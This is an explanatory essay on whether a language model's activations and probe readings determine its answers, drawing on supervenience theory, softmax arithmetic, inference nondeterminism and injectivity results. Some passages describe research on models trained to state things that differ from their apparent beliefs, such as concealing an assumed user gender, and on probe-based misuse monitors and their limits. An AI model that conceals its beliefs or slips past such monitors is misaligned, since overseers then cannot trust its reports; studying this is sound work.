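# Whether an AI system's internal states determine its reported beliefs across contexts

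## What is being asked, and what does "determine" mean here?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When a user asks it whether something is true, it computes an answer from numbers inside a neural network, and researchers can record those numbers while the program runs. They want to know whether the numbers determine the answer, how much of the recording they need to predict it, and whether the link still holds when the conversation, role or model version changes.

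A model might correctly answer no when a user asks, "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", then answer yes in a later conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this question in a set of basic science questions for Gemma 3, a model from Google. With nothing before the question, Gemma answered 99.0% of the set correctly. After a short script in which the user announces "opposite day" and two questions receive deliberately wrong answers, it answered 11.8% correctly. When a conversation about machine consciousness came first instead, accuracy fell only to 95.0%. These percentages are for the whole set, not the sound question alone.

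The trained network was the same when the model answered no and when it answered yes. The preceding text differed, and so did many of the numbers the network computed on the way to its answer. These differences do little to explain the change in answer, because any two conversations differ in many such numbers, even when they end in the same answer. It is less clear whether some smaller summary of those numbers also had to differ, such as a measure of how far the network represents a statement as true.

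### How a language model produces an answer

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The network then processes the tokens using its weights, which are numbers set by training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each text. In the vacuum case, the weights were the same on both occasions but the activations were different.

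Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how the transformer, the usual design, processes text. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the network looks up in a table. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates to every vector. The first update, attention, brings in information from the current position in the text and all earlier ones, so the words "opposite day" can affect the processing of a question several lines later. The second, the feed-forward step, works on each position separately. The resulting vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state, so a text of 500 tokens in a network of 40 layers yields 20,000 hidden states. The network's components exchange information through these vectors, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes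 as the only channel between layers and positions. The complete internal state on that occasion consists of the hidden states and the intermediate results of the attention and feed-forward steps.

The answer comes from the last hidden state at the last position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the final step as

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

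Here h is that last hidden state, LN is a normalisation that rescales it, and W is a matrix of weights with one row for each vocabulary entry. Multiplying the rescaled state by W gives each entry a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all entries. If "No" scores 5, "Yes" scores 3, and everything else scores too low to matter, "No" has a probability of about 0.88 and "Yes" about 0.12.

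The program can either always take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With the probabilities above, a random draw produces "Yes" about once in eight runs. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

### Probes and steering

A complete internal state contains too many numbers for anyone to inspect, so researchers look for features, which are summaries they can read off the activations. To find them, they usually use a probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes as a small model trained on the hidden states of a larger one.

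Lampinen and colleagues, for example, built a probe for factual accuracy. They wrote sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" was right as often as "no". They completed every question with both answers and recorded the hidden state while the network processed the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on 90% of the questions to separate the correct completions from the incorrect ones, and kept the other 10% for testing. The regression finds a direction in the space of hidden states and scores a new hidden state by how far it extends in that direction, which reduces a long vector to one number.

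Unlike probing, steering changes the model's computation. A researcher alters a hidden state partway through a run, typically by adding a vector in a chosen direction, lets the remaining layers process the altered state, and compares the output with what the model would have produced without the change.

A signal that a probe can read may not be usable for steering the model's output. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined probes for hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with apparent assurance. Steering failed to correct these errors in all seven models studied. In every model above 410 million parameters (weights), the model's own output confidence detected hallucinations at least as well as the probes did. The steering failures do not prove that the signal plays no part in the computation, since steering can also fail when a researcher applies it at the wrong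 layer or by the wrong amount.

### What "belief" can name

The sentence "the model believes that sound cannot travel through a vacuum" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model answers "no" when asked whether sound can travel through a vacuum. It can refer to the probability the model assigns to that answer, which is 0.88 in the example above. Or it can mean that the model holds a belief, which its answer may sincerely express or conceal.

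The difference between what a model says and any belief behind it matters most in research on lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it is false. They consider a model that claims the sky is green because of further training. The same statement could have three explanations. The model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe the sky is green. Or it may have acquired a reflex that links the question to the answer, with no sense of asserting anything false.

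They also trained models whose statements differ from their apparent beliefs. One model assumes the user is female in the reasoning it writes before answering, and it uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French. But when asked directly whether it believes the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

"Reported belief" here means what a system states as true when asked, without implying that it holds a belief in any deeper sense. The distinction affects what internal states could determine. If the weights and the final hidden state are the same on two occasions, the next-token probabilities are also the same, because the last step computes them from that state. The words may still differ if the program draws tokens at random. Whether a belief would also have to be the same depends on what a belief is, which the formula above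 doesn't define.

### Supervenience

Philosophers call this relation supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) puts it. The entry gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco painting molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because nobody could change those without changing the molecules. The colours and shapes therefore supervene on the molecular make-up of the canvas. Authorship and auction price do not, because they can differ between two paintings with the same molecular make-up.

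For a language model, A is the reported belief and B, the base, is the activations or some feature of them. The claim is that two occasions with the same base must have the same report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* uses "determine" to describe this relation from B to A, so B determines A if sameness in B implies sameness in A.

The word "cannot" extends the claim beyond the cases observed so far. One pair of occasions that match exactly in the base but differ in the answer would refute it, while a thousand pairs that match in both would support it without establishing it.

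Supervenience claims also usually run in one direction. Different internal states can lead to the same answer, just as different arrangements of molecules can give a gas the same temperature, but the same internal state cannot lead to different answers. For example, "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Is there sound in a vacuum?" produce different activations, and a model may well answer no to both. The opposite-day result is consistent with the claim that the complete internal state fixes the report, because the activations differed along with the answers. It would count against a narrower claim about one feature if that feature stayed the same while the answer changed.

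Writing about value in 1922, G. E. Moore held that two things cannot differ in quality without differing in their intrinsic nature. R. M. Hare used the word "supervenience" for this idea in 1952. He argued that we cannot call St Francis a good man and then maintain that another man who behaved in exactly the same way, in exactly the same circumstances, might not have been good. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970. He denied that laws connect the mental with the physical but still wanted to say that the mental depends on the physical, so he proposed that no two events could be alike in every physical respect and differ in a mental one. Jaegwon Kim and others then studied the relation for its own sake, and in the 1980s Kim distinguished a weak form, which compares things within one possible world, from a strong form, which compares them across worlds.

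### A constraint without an explanation

Interest in supervenience has since declined. Karen Bennett, a philosopher at Rutgers University who co-wrote the Stanford entry, explains why in *Supervenience* (2025), an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. She argues that a supervenience claim states a constraint but leaves open what explains or enforces it. She quotes Simon Blackburn's 1984 remark that supervenience is "usually quite uninteresting by itself", and that what is interesting is the reason it holds.

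Bennett gives the example of circles, which cannot differ in area without differing in radius, or vice versa, so each property supervenes on the other. If supervenience were the same as making something so, the radius and the area would each make the other what it is, which Bennett holds is impossible. She adds that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether someone named Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today, simply because the sum can never come out differently.

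Both cases have counterparts in work on language models. The factual-accuracy probe described above reads hidden states as the network processes the answer word. By then the answer is part of the text, so those states could vary with the answer without having helped produce it. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their design offers no straightforward way to verify a causal role. The T-shirt case corresponds to a hypothetical model that answers no to the vacuum question in every conversation. Its answer would supervene on any feature, even an unrelated one such as the weather. Questions whose answers change are therefore a better test of whether a feature fixes the report than questions with stable answers.

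"Determine" has a thin sense, in which if one thing is the same, another must be too, and a thicker sense, in which the first thing is also the reason for the second. William Lycan coined the word "superdupervenience" for cases where the guarantee in the thin sense can be explained. The last step of a language model's computation is such a case, because its formula explains why the same final hidden state always gives the same probabilities. No comparable formula connects a probe's reading to the model's answer, so both kinds of claim need experimental evidence there.

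### Why monitoring depends on it

Anyone who monitors a model by reading its activations relies on some version of the thin claim. They use the reading to infer something they cannot observe directly, such as an upcoming answer, a hidden belief or a harmful purpose. If the same reading could occur with different answers, beliefs or purposes, it would not be enough on its own to infer which one was present.

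Google already uses probes as such monitors in public versions of Gemini, to detect attempts at misuse such as cyber attacks. The work that Kramár and colleagues describe informed this deployment. The probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model has already computed. They classify requests rather than beliefs, but the inference has the same form. A monitor of this kind can be useful despite exceptions, as long as its makers know how frequent they are. But probes can do worse on new kinds of input. Probes trained only on short texts did badly on long ones, and combining more varied training data with a different probe design recovered only part of the loss.

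Claims about belief require stronger evidence. An auditor might want to state, with at least 95% confidence, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, but Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support such a statement. Updates add another difficulty because they change the model's weights, so the same hidden state can lead to a different answer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), treats whether a monitor still works after a model update as a separate problem from how well it worked before.

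## How do weak and strong supervenience differ for an AI system?

Weak supervenience requires equal probe readings to go with the same answer within each version of a model, while strong supervenience also requires this across versions. Suppose an auditor finds that a certain reading goes with a certain answer in one version. Weak supervenience lets her rely on that link throughout that version, but she needs strong supervenience to keep relying on it after the developer retrains the model.

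### The definitions

Jaegwon Kim defined both forms in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. His 1987 definitions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, amount to this:

- A-properties *weakly* supervene on B-properties if, in every possible world, any two individuals with the same B-properties have the same A-properties.
- A-properties *strongly* supervene on B-properties if, for any worlds w1 and w2, an individual in w1 and an individual in w2 with the same B-properties have the same A-properties.

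The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a machine that copies a person's physical make-up. If mental properties weakly supervene on physical ones, a copy produced on Earth has the same mental characteristics as the original. If they strongly supervene, so does a copy built from the same blueprint in another possible world. Strong supervenience applies within a single world as well as between worlds, so it implies weak supervenience over the same range of worlds, but the reverse does not hold in general.

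Kim had already given another formulation in 1984, using the symbol □ for "necessarily":

Weak: □∀x∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & ∀y(Gy → Fy))]

Strong: □∀x∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

The weak formula means that, in every possible world, anything with an A-property F also has some B-property G such that everything in that world with G has F. The strong formula adds a second necessity operator (□), so that everything with G has F in other worlds as well.

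Kim at first took the two formulations to be equivalent, but the formulas with □ require more. They require a B-property that guarantees the A-property, whereas the possible-worlds versions only require things alike in B to be alike in A. Suppose the only property in the base is that a detector for false statements fires, and a model answers "no" when it fires and "yes" when it does not. The possible-worlds version holds, because occasions that are alike with respect to the detector are alike in their answers. The □ version fails, because when the model answers "yes" the occasion has no base property to guarantee that answer. The entry that Bennett co-wrote explains that the formulations are equivalent if the base also includes everything one can build from its members with "not", "and", "or", "some" and "all". "The detector does not fire" would then be a base property.

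The possible-worlds version is closer to what researchers can test, because it only asks them to compare pairs of occasions.

### Occasions and settings

To apply these definitions to a language model, someone has to decide what plays the part of an individual and what plays the part of a world. Here the individual is an occasion, meaning one instance of a system answering one question. The world is a setting, meaning whatever the investigator holds fixed when comparing occasions, such as the weights, the rule for choosing tokens, the tools, the instructions or the audience. The definitions then read:

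- Weak: within any one setting, occasions alike in the base are alike in their reports.
- Strong: occasions alike in the base are alike in their reports even when they belong to different settings.

Treating occasions as the individuals is a modelling choice. It is convenient because the same model can answer no on Monday and yes on Tuesday, so if the model were the individual, every comparison would also have to specify a time. Philosophers have also applied supervenience to things other than ordinary objects. Davidson spoke of events, and in 1982 Terence Horgan proposed a version that compares regions of space-time.

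Settings differ from possible worlds in two ways. A possible world includes everything that is the case in it, so two models running on neighbouring servers are in the same world even though they are in different settings. A world also contains only the individuals that exist in it, whereas a setting includes every occasion that could arise under the fixed conditions, including answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. A weak claim about one model therefore already covers cases that researchers have not observed.

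Settings also cover a much narrower range of possibilities than possible worlds do. Philosophers sometimes narrow the range of worlds too, using an accessibility relation that might admit only worlds with our laws of physics. An auditor could similarly admit only three released versions of a model, with any instructions, as long as the program always takes the most probable token. A strong claim over that range would not cover a fourth version, or the same three versions if the program began drawing tokens at random.

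A statement such as "the probe reading determines the answer" is therefore incomplete without a stated base, report property and range of settings. A complete version might read, "In Gemma 3, when the program always takes the most probable token, if the factual-accuracy reading at a given layer is the same on two occasions, the yes/no answer is also the same, whatever conversation came before." The base is the probe reading, the report property is the yes/no answer, and the range is one model under one decoding rule.

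The report property could instead be the exact wording or the probability of "Yes", and this choice can change whether supervenience holds. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73 on one occasion and 0.60 on another, and the base is the same on both, then the base does not determine the probability. It may still determine the most probable answer, which is "Yes" both times.

### Two models that read the same state differently

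A small example shows how weak supervenience can hold while strong supervenience fails. The model in this example would have only two numbers in its last hidden state and two entries in its vocabulary, "Yes" and "No". It would have no normalisation step, so the scores would come straight from the hidden state.

In model 1, the score for "Yes" is the first number and the score for "No" is the second. If the hidden state is (2, 1), the softmax function gives

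P(Yes) = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

Model 2 swaps the two, so "Yes" gets the second number and "No" gets the first. The same hidden state now gives

P(Yes) = e¹ / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27

| Last hidden state | P(Yes) in model 1 | P(Yes) in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (1, 2) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Here each model is a setting, the last hidden state is the base, and P(Yes) is the report property. Whatever the input text, P(Yes) at the state (2, 1) is always 0.73 in model 1 and 0.27 in model 2. Every other state also fixes P(Yes) within each model, so weak supervenience holds. Strong supervenience fails because two occasions with the state (2, 1), one in each model, differ in P(Yes).

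Mark Moyer (2008), in *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, describes the difference in terms of functions. Weak supervenience requires each world to have a function that takes an individual's B-properties to its A-properties, which may differ between worlds. Strong supervenience requires the same function in every world. For a hidden state (a, b), the function is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)) in model 1 and 1/(1 + e^(a−b)) in model 2. Neither function gives the right probability in both models.

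Strong supervenience holds again if the base includes the weights. In both models the probabilities are softmax(W · h), with h the hidden state and W the output weights. W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model 1, and the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) in model 2. The probabilities are therefore the same function of h and W in both models. The two occasions in the counterexample no longer have the same base, because W differs between them.

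If the base includes all the weights, two occasions can match only when they come from models with identical weights. The strong claim about the hidden state and weights together then amounts to the original weak claim about the hidden state alone, so it doesn't help an auditor with a retrained model. Adding only the output step to the base is more useful, because two versions that differ in their earlier layers but share that step must give the same probabilities whenever they reach the same last hidden state.

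The result also depends on the report property. Suppose the auditor asks how confident the model is, measured by the probability of its more likely answer. In the state (2, 1), that probability is 0.73 in both models, although it belongs to "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. The two models are equally confident in every state, because swapping the scores only swaps the two probabilities. Across these two models, the hidden state therefore determines the confidence but not the answer.

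If two models' hidden states differ in size, no state of one can equal a state of the other. A strong supervenience claim about raw hidden states would then hold trivially across the two models, because there would be no matching pairs to test. A meaningful test needs a base that researchers can measure in both models, such as a probe score, and a reason to think that equal scores mean the same thing in each.

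### Choosing what belongs to the setting

An investigator can treat the audience, like the weights, as part of the setting. Suppose a model tells a supporter of some policy that the policy worked and tells an opponent that it did not, while a truth probe gives the same reading both times. This pair refutes only strong supervenience if the audience is part of the setting, and refutes weak supervenience as well if it is not.

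| Where the audience goes | What the pair shows |
|---|---|
| Each setting has one fixed audience | Strong supervenience fails, but weak supervenience may still hold |
| One setting includes both audiences | Weak and strong supervenience both fail |
| The audience is part of the base | Neither fails, because the occasions no longer match |

The model does the same thing in all three cases, but a question about weak supervenience becomes one about strong supervenience when the investigator counts the audience as part of the setting.

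The same choice arises with instructions. Gemma 3's answers changed sharply after the opposite-day script that Lampinen and colleagues used. Comparing answers with and without the script can test a strong claim, but it can test a weak one only if the script counts as ordinary variation in the preceding text rather than as part of the setting. The comparison refutes either kind of claim about a feature only if that feature had the same value on both occasions.

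An investigator could protect a claim of weak supervenience from counterexamples by dividing the settings finely enough. If every occasion had its own setting, no setting would contain two occasions to compare, and the claim would be trivially true. If all the occasions belonged to one setting, weak and strong supervenience would be equivalent. Readers learn little from a report that "weak supervenience holds" unless it also lists what varied within each setting.

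Chen and Yoshimi, writing about the mind-body problem, point out that variants of supervenience are not empirically equivalent, so data could support one and not another. For a language model, testing a weak claim means looking for matching occasions within one setting, such as across many conversations with the same model. Testing a strong claim also means looking for matches between settings. Researchers who collect pairs from only one model have not tested the comparison with another model, however many pairs they collect.

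### Kim's objection to weak supervenience

Hare and Davidson, who helped bring supervenience into ethics and the philosophy of mind, both said they meant only the weak form. Hare said this about values in 1984. Davidson said it about the mental in reply to Kim, who had argued that strong supervenience would commit Davidson to the mental-physical laws he denied.

Kim objected that weak supervenience is too weak to express dependence. It constrains each world separately, so the way mental properties match physical ones in one world doesn't limit how they match in another. In a 1990 paper that Moyer quotes, Kim called it "unsuitable for any dependency thesis with modal force", meaning any claim about what would have to be true in other possible circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that weak supervenience even allows a world physically identical to ours in which nobody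 is conscious. Such a world is allowed because nobody in it would have a mind, so people who are physically alike would also be mentally alike.

The two small models have the same gap. Suppose an auditor is certain that (2, 1) always gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73 in model 1, and knows that the hidden state also fixes P(Yes) in model 2. She still wouldn't know whether (2, 1) gives 0.73, 0.27 or some other value in model 2. Weak supervenience would hold even if model 2 gave "Yes" a probability of 0.01 in every state.

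Anyone who accepts weak supervenience but denies the strong form also has to explain why the same base can go with "Yes" in one world and "No" in another, while no single world can contain both cases. Simon Blackburn called this restriction the "ban on mixed worlds" and argued that it needs an explanation.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having asserted a truth supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on what a person asserts. If two people in the same possible world assert exactly the same propositions, either both have asserted a truth or neither has, because each proposition is either true or false in that world. If they are in different possible worlds, the facts may differ, so one of them may have asserted a truth and the other only falsehoods.

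The explanation for the small models is equally simple. All the occasions in one setting share the same output weights, so a given hidden state always produces the same scores in that setting. Different settings have different output weights.

The explanation is less obvious when the answer changes with the audience or an instruction. If a truth probe gives the same reading but the model answers supporters and opponents of a policy differently, something else in its computation must differ, since the weights are the same. The weak claim doesn't specify what that is.

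### Moyer's reply

Moyer argues that Kim underestimated weak supervenience, and that it is equivalent to strong supervenience for a large class of properties. His argument uses a recombination principle: for any individual in one world and any individual in another, some world contains intrinsic duplicates of both. A thing's intrinsic properties are those it has because of how it is in itself, such as its shape. Being an aunt is not intrinsic, because it depends on having a niece or nephew.

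If strong supervenience fails, there are two individuals, perhaps in different worlds, with the same B-properties but different A-properties. By the recombination principle, some third world contains duplicates of both. If the A- and B-properties are intrinsic, the duplicates have them too, so two individuals in that world are alike in B but different in A, and weak supervenience also fails. Therefore, for intrinsic properties, weak supervenience implies strong supervenience.

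Moyer extends the argument to properties that depend only on a thing's surroundings. For example, whether someone has a brother depends on the lives of their parents and their parents' sons, so duplicating a large enough region of space and time would preserve this property.

The argument fails for properties that depend on the world as a whole. In Moyer's example, Bob is the tallest in his world at 7 feet 11 inches, and Sue is the tallest in hers at 8 feet 5 inches. Duplicates of both cannot each be the tallest in a single world. Within any one world, people of the same height are either all the tallest or none are, so being the tallest weakly supervenes on height. It does not strongly supervene on height, because someone as tall as Bob would not be the tallest in Sue's world. It does strongly supervene on a person's height together with the height of the tallest person in their world.

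Moyer thinks every case of merely weak supervenience is like this. If A supervenes weakly but not strongly on B, then A strongly supervenes on B together with some fact about the world as a whole. He concludes that, contrary to Kim, weak supervenience does carry information across worlds. But he argues that it is still of no use to philosophers, because when they want to understand how the mental depends on the physical, or the moral on the natural, the strong form will hold wherever the weak one does. He reaches a similar conclusion about global supervenience, which compares whole worlds. Shagrir (2013), in *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited*, instead favours a strong version of global supervenience over all other forms.

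### Do reports and features meet Moyer's condition?

Moyer's argument requires that individuals from different possible worlds can be combined freely in another world. He builds this requirement into his definition of "intrinsic", so the question becomes whether the properties under discussion are intrinsic in that sense. If we treat occasions as individuals and settings as worlds, the condition would be that any two occasions from different settings can occur together in some third setting, with each one's base and report unchanged.

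When the settings are models with fixed weights, the condition fails. Suppose the state (2, 1) occurs on one occasion in model 1 with a P(Yes) of 0.73, and on another in model 2 with a P(Yes) of 0.27. These occasions cannot be combined in one model, because a single set of output weights cannot turn (2, 1) into both probabilities. An occasion also constrains the others in its setting, since whenever (2, 1) recurs in model 1, P(Yes) must again be 0.73.

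On the ordinary understanding of possible worlds, P(Yes) does not even weakly supervene on the hidden state in Kim's original sense. One world can contain a computer running model 1 and another running model 2, and their hidden states can match while their probabilities differ. This agrees with Moyer, because a duplicate of a whole computer has the same weights. Weak supervenience holds in the small example only because the translation puts the two models in different settings. If the setting were a commercial service that sent some questions to model 1 and others to model 2, the weak claim would fail there too.

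Instructions and audiences usually meet the condition if the investigator allows mixed settings. The same weights can process one conversation with a supporter of a policy and another with an opponent, so it is easy to construct a setting that includes both audiences. If a weak claim holds in that setting, the same readings go with the same answers across both audiences, as the strong claim requires. Researchers can check this by pooling the conversations and looking for pairs with the same readings but different answers. They can't use this check to compare different weights when each setting has fixed weights, because no single setting includes both versions.

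Whether a feature is intrinsic to an occasion depends on how the investigator defines it. How far a hidden state extends along a fixed direction depends only on that state, so it is the same wherever the state occurs. But suppose a monitor flags the highest 1% of readings in a deployment. Being flagged is then not intrinsic, because it depends on the other readings. Two equal readings in the same deployment get the same result, but a reading of 0.8 might be flagged in a deployment of routine requests and not in one during a wave of attacks.

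When a weak claim about a model holds and the strong one fails, Moyer's general result still suggests that some factor that is constant within each setting but differs between settings must be affecting the report. In the small example, that factor is the output weights. They play the role for a setting that a fact about a whole world plays in Moyer's argument.

Moyer's conclusion that merely weak supervenience is useless does not apply to language models, however. He considers whether laws connecting the mental and the physical could produce it, since such laws might vary from world to world. He answers that if they can vary, some worlds will have no such laws, so the mental will not be a function of the physical there and even weak supervenience will fail. If he compares only worlds with the same laws, the link becomes strong, unless it also depends on some further fact about the whole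 world. Output weights also vary from setting to setting, but every language model has some, and they always turn a given last hidden state into definite probabilities. Merely weak supervenience is therefore ordinary when models differ in their output weights, and the weak claim is the one that matters to an auditor concerned with a single version.

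## Does the complete internal state fix the answer?

With the weights fixed, a language model's complete internal state fixes the probability of every answer the model could give. This follows from how the program computes those probabilities, so it needs no experiment to establish it. The state does not fix which answer the program prints, because the program may choose words at random. The claim about probabilities is also not very informative, because two different prompts almost never produce the same state, so there are almost no cases to compare.

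### From the state to a whole answer

For a one-word answer, the last hidden state at the last position is enough, because the program computes the next-token probabilities from it.

Longer answers depend on more of the state. Suppose the model answers, "No, because sound needs a medium." After the program adds "No" to the text, the network computes hidden states for that position, using attention to bring in information from every earlier position. The program has usually stored this information to avoid computing it again. The second token therefore depends on the stored results for the question as well as on the word "No". In principle, two occasions could have the same last hidden state, and so the same probability of "No", but different states at earlier positions, and the answers could then continue differently.

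The complete state includes those earlier positions, so it fixes the later probabilities too. If S is the complete state just before the answer begins, the probability that the answer starts with tokens t1, t2 and t3 is

P(t1, t2, t3 | S) = P(t1 | S) · P(t2 | S, t1) · P(t3 | S, t1, t2)

The probability of each token depends only on the weights, S, and the tokens already chosen. If "No" has a probability of 0.88, a comma after it 0.50, and "because" after that 0.40, the probability that the answer begins "No, because" is their product, about 0.18.

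The recording has to stop before the answer begins. If it continues to the end, it contains the activations for the answer's tokens, which reveal the words much as a transcript would.

### Random draws

Suppose the state gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73 and "No" 0.27, as in the two-number model of the previous section, and the program draws at random. Two draws from the same state disagree when one produces "Yes" and the other "No", which has a probability of

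2 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.39

So the two answers differ about 39% of the time. Each disagreement is a counterexample, because the same model gives different reports from the same activations. The printed word therefore does not supervene on the activations, even weakly, although its probability does. The rate of disagreement reaches 50% when the two words are equally likely and falls to about 2% when one of them has a probability of 0.99.

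Programs imitate chance with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. For this draw, a program might take a number u between 0 and 1 and print "Yes" if u is below 0.73. Adding u to the base restores supervenience, since the same state and the same u always give the same word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a study of randomness in AI agents, treats fixing the seed as the remedy for this kind of variation. But u has nothing to do with sound or vacuums, so including it doesn't help explain how the model treats the question. It is more useful to take the probability of "Yes" as the report property. If the program does not display that probability, an investigator can estimate it by running the same question many times.

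Most programs also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Scores of 2 and 1 give "Yes" a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5, with the same activations in both cases. The activations therefore determine the probabilities used in the draw only when the temperature is fixed. At temperature zero, the program skips the draw and takes the most probable token.

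### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model should produce the same text every time it is given the same prompt, but in practice it often does not. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, when rounding to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101.

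In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that these differences arise mainly because the load on the server varies, a conclusion highlighted by Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted the lab's post on his blog. Engineers had often blamed the parallel processors that run language models, on the theory that these finish their additions in an unpredictable order. As *The Token Not Taken* summarises the lab's argument, the processor's routines can give identical results every time for an input of a given size. But a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the routines group their additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

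The lab also released routines whose results do not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built on these routines. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, reports second-hand that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs with ordinary routines and the same output every time with the new ones.

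Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size affects a model's hidden states. The experiment ran three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on film reviews, text messages and questions, in batches of 4, 8 and 16 and in several number formats. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, changing only the batch size moved the hidden states by a median of about 1% of their length. On the reviews and messages, it changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and the text differed by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. In a 32-bit format, the text was identical in all 5,610 comparisons for each model.

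A shift of 1% can change a word when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If "No" scores 5.00 and "Not" 4.99, a small rounding error can reverse their order. The program then adds a different word to the text, and everything after it may change. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes another way to make outputs repeatable, describes small errors that spread through layers and successive tokens until they alter the text. In Khatri's measurements, however, the error at the prompt grew by a median factor of only 1.01 from one layer to the next. The large differences came after a token had changed.

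*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also gives near-ties as the explanation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines token probabilities instead of text, and points out that shifts in them may also matter when the program samples at random. Two runs of the same prompt at temperature 1 could differ slightly in the probability of "Yes" before the program draws a word.

These findings refute the claim that the prompt, the weights and the decoding rule together fix the answer. They do not refute the claim about activations, because the rounding changed the activations before it changed the words, so the paired runs had different activations.

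The claim about the last hidden state needs a small correction for real hardware. Multiplying that state by the output weights involves many additions, and their rounding can also depend on the batch. Two runs with the same last hidden state could therefore produce slightly different scores and, in a near-tie, different words. The claim holds exactly only if the investigator fixes the order of the additions, for example by using the routines that do not depend on the batch.

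Other users can affect the computation more directly in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some groups of weights, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that experts can accept only a limited number of tokens, so other requests in the batch can affect which experts process a given token. Here too, the prompt alone does not fix the computation, but a record of the activations would show the difference.

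### Different prompts have different states

Apart from these effects of batching and rounding, the same prompt always leads to the same state. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that almost every model of the usual design is also injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different states. In these models, the last hidden state at the last position therefore determines the prompt.

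This is surprising because many of a network's components are not injective, but there is no contradiction. Lozeve, in *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a blog post about the work, describes the immediate reaction as "this is nonsense" and suggests that readers may find the title misleading or deliberately provocative. LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so it gives (1, 2) and (2, 3) the same result. However, the theorem is about the vectors that actual prompts produce, which are a finite number of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A non-injective step merges two prompts only if it gives their particular vectors the same result.

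The theorem applies to transformers that process text from left to right, with at least one attention head in each block of layers. It makes four further assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- The network's components are real-analytic, which means that a power series reproduces each of them near every point. The exponential function is an example.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as the normal distribution.
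- Training consists of a finite number of steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, the probability is one that all prompts up to the maximum length have different last hidden states.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' last hidden states as a function of the weights. For example, suppose a network has a single weight θ, and its state is θ for one prompt and θ² for the other. The two states are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, which has probability zero if θ comes from a continuous distribution.

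A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. So even in a network with many weights, where the choices of weights that make two prompts collide could form a complicated set, that set has measure zero if at least one choice gives the prompts different states. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a choice by hand. If the prompts differ at the last token, they switch off the rest of the network, so the last hidden state is just the vector for that token and its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they make one attention head read almost entirely from the first position where the prompts differ.

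There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero has measure zero, so random initial weights avoid all the collisions with probability one. Training could undo this only if a step of gradient descent compressed a region of possible weights with positive volume into one with zero volume. The researchers show that a step can stretch or bend such a region but cannot reduce its volume to zero.

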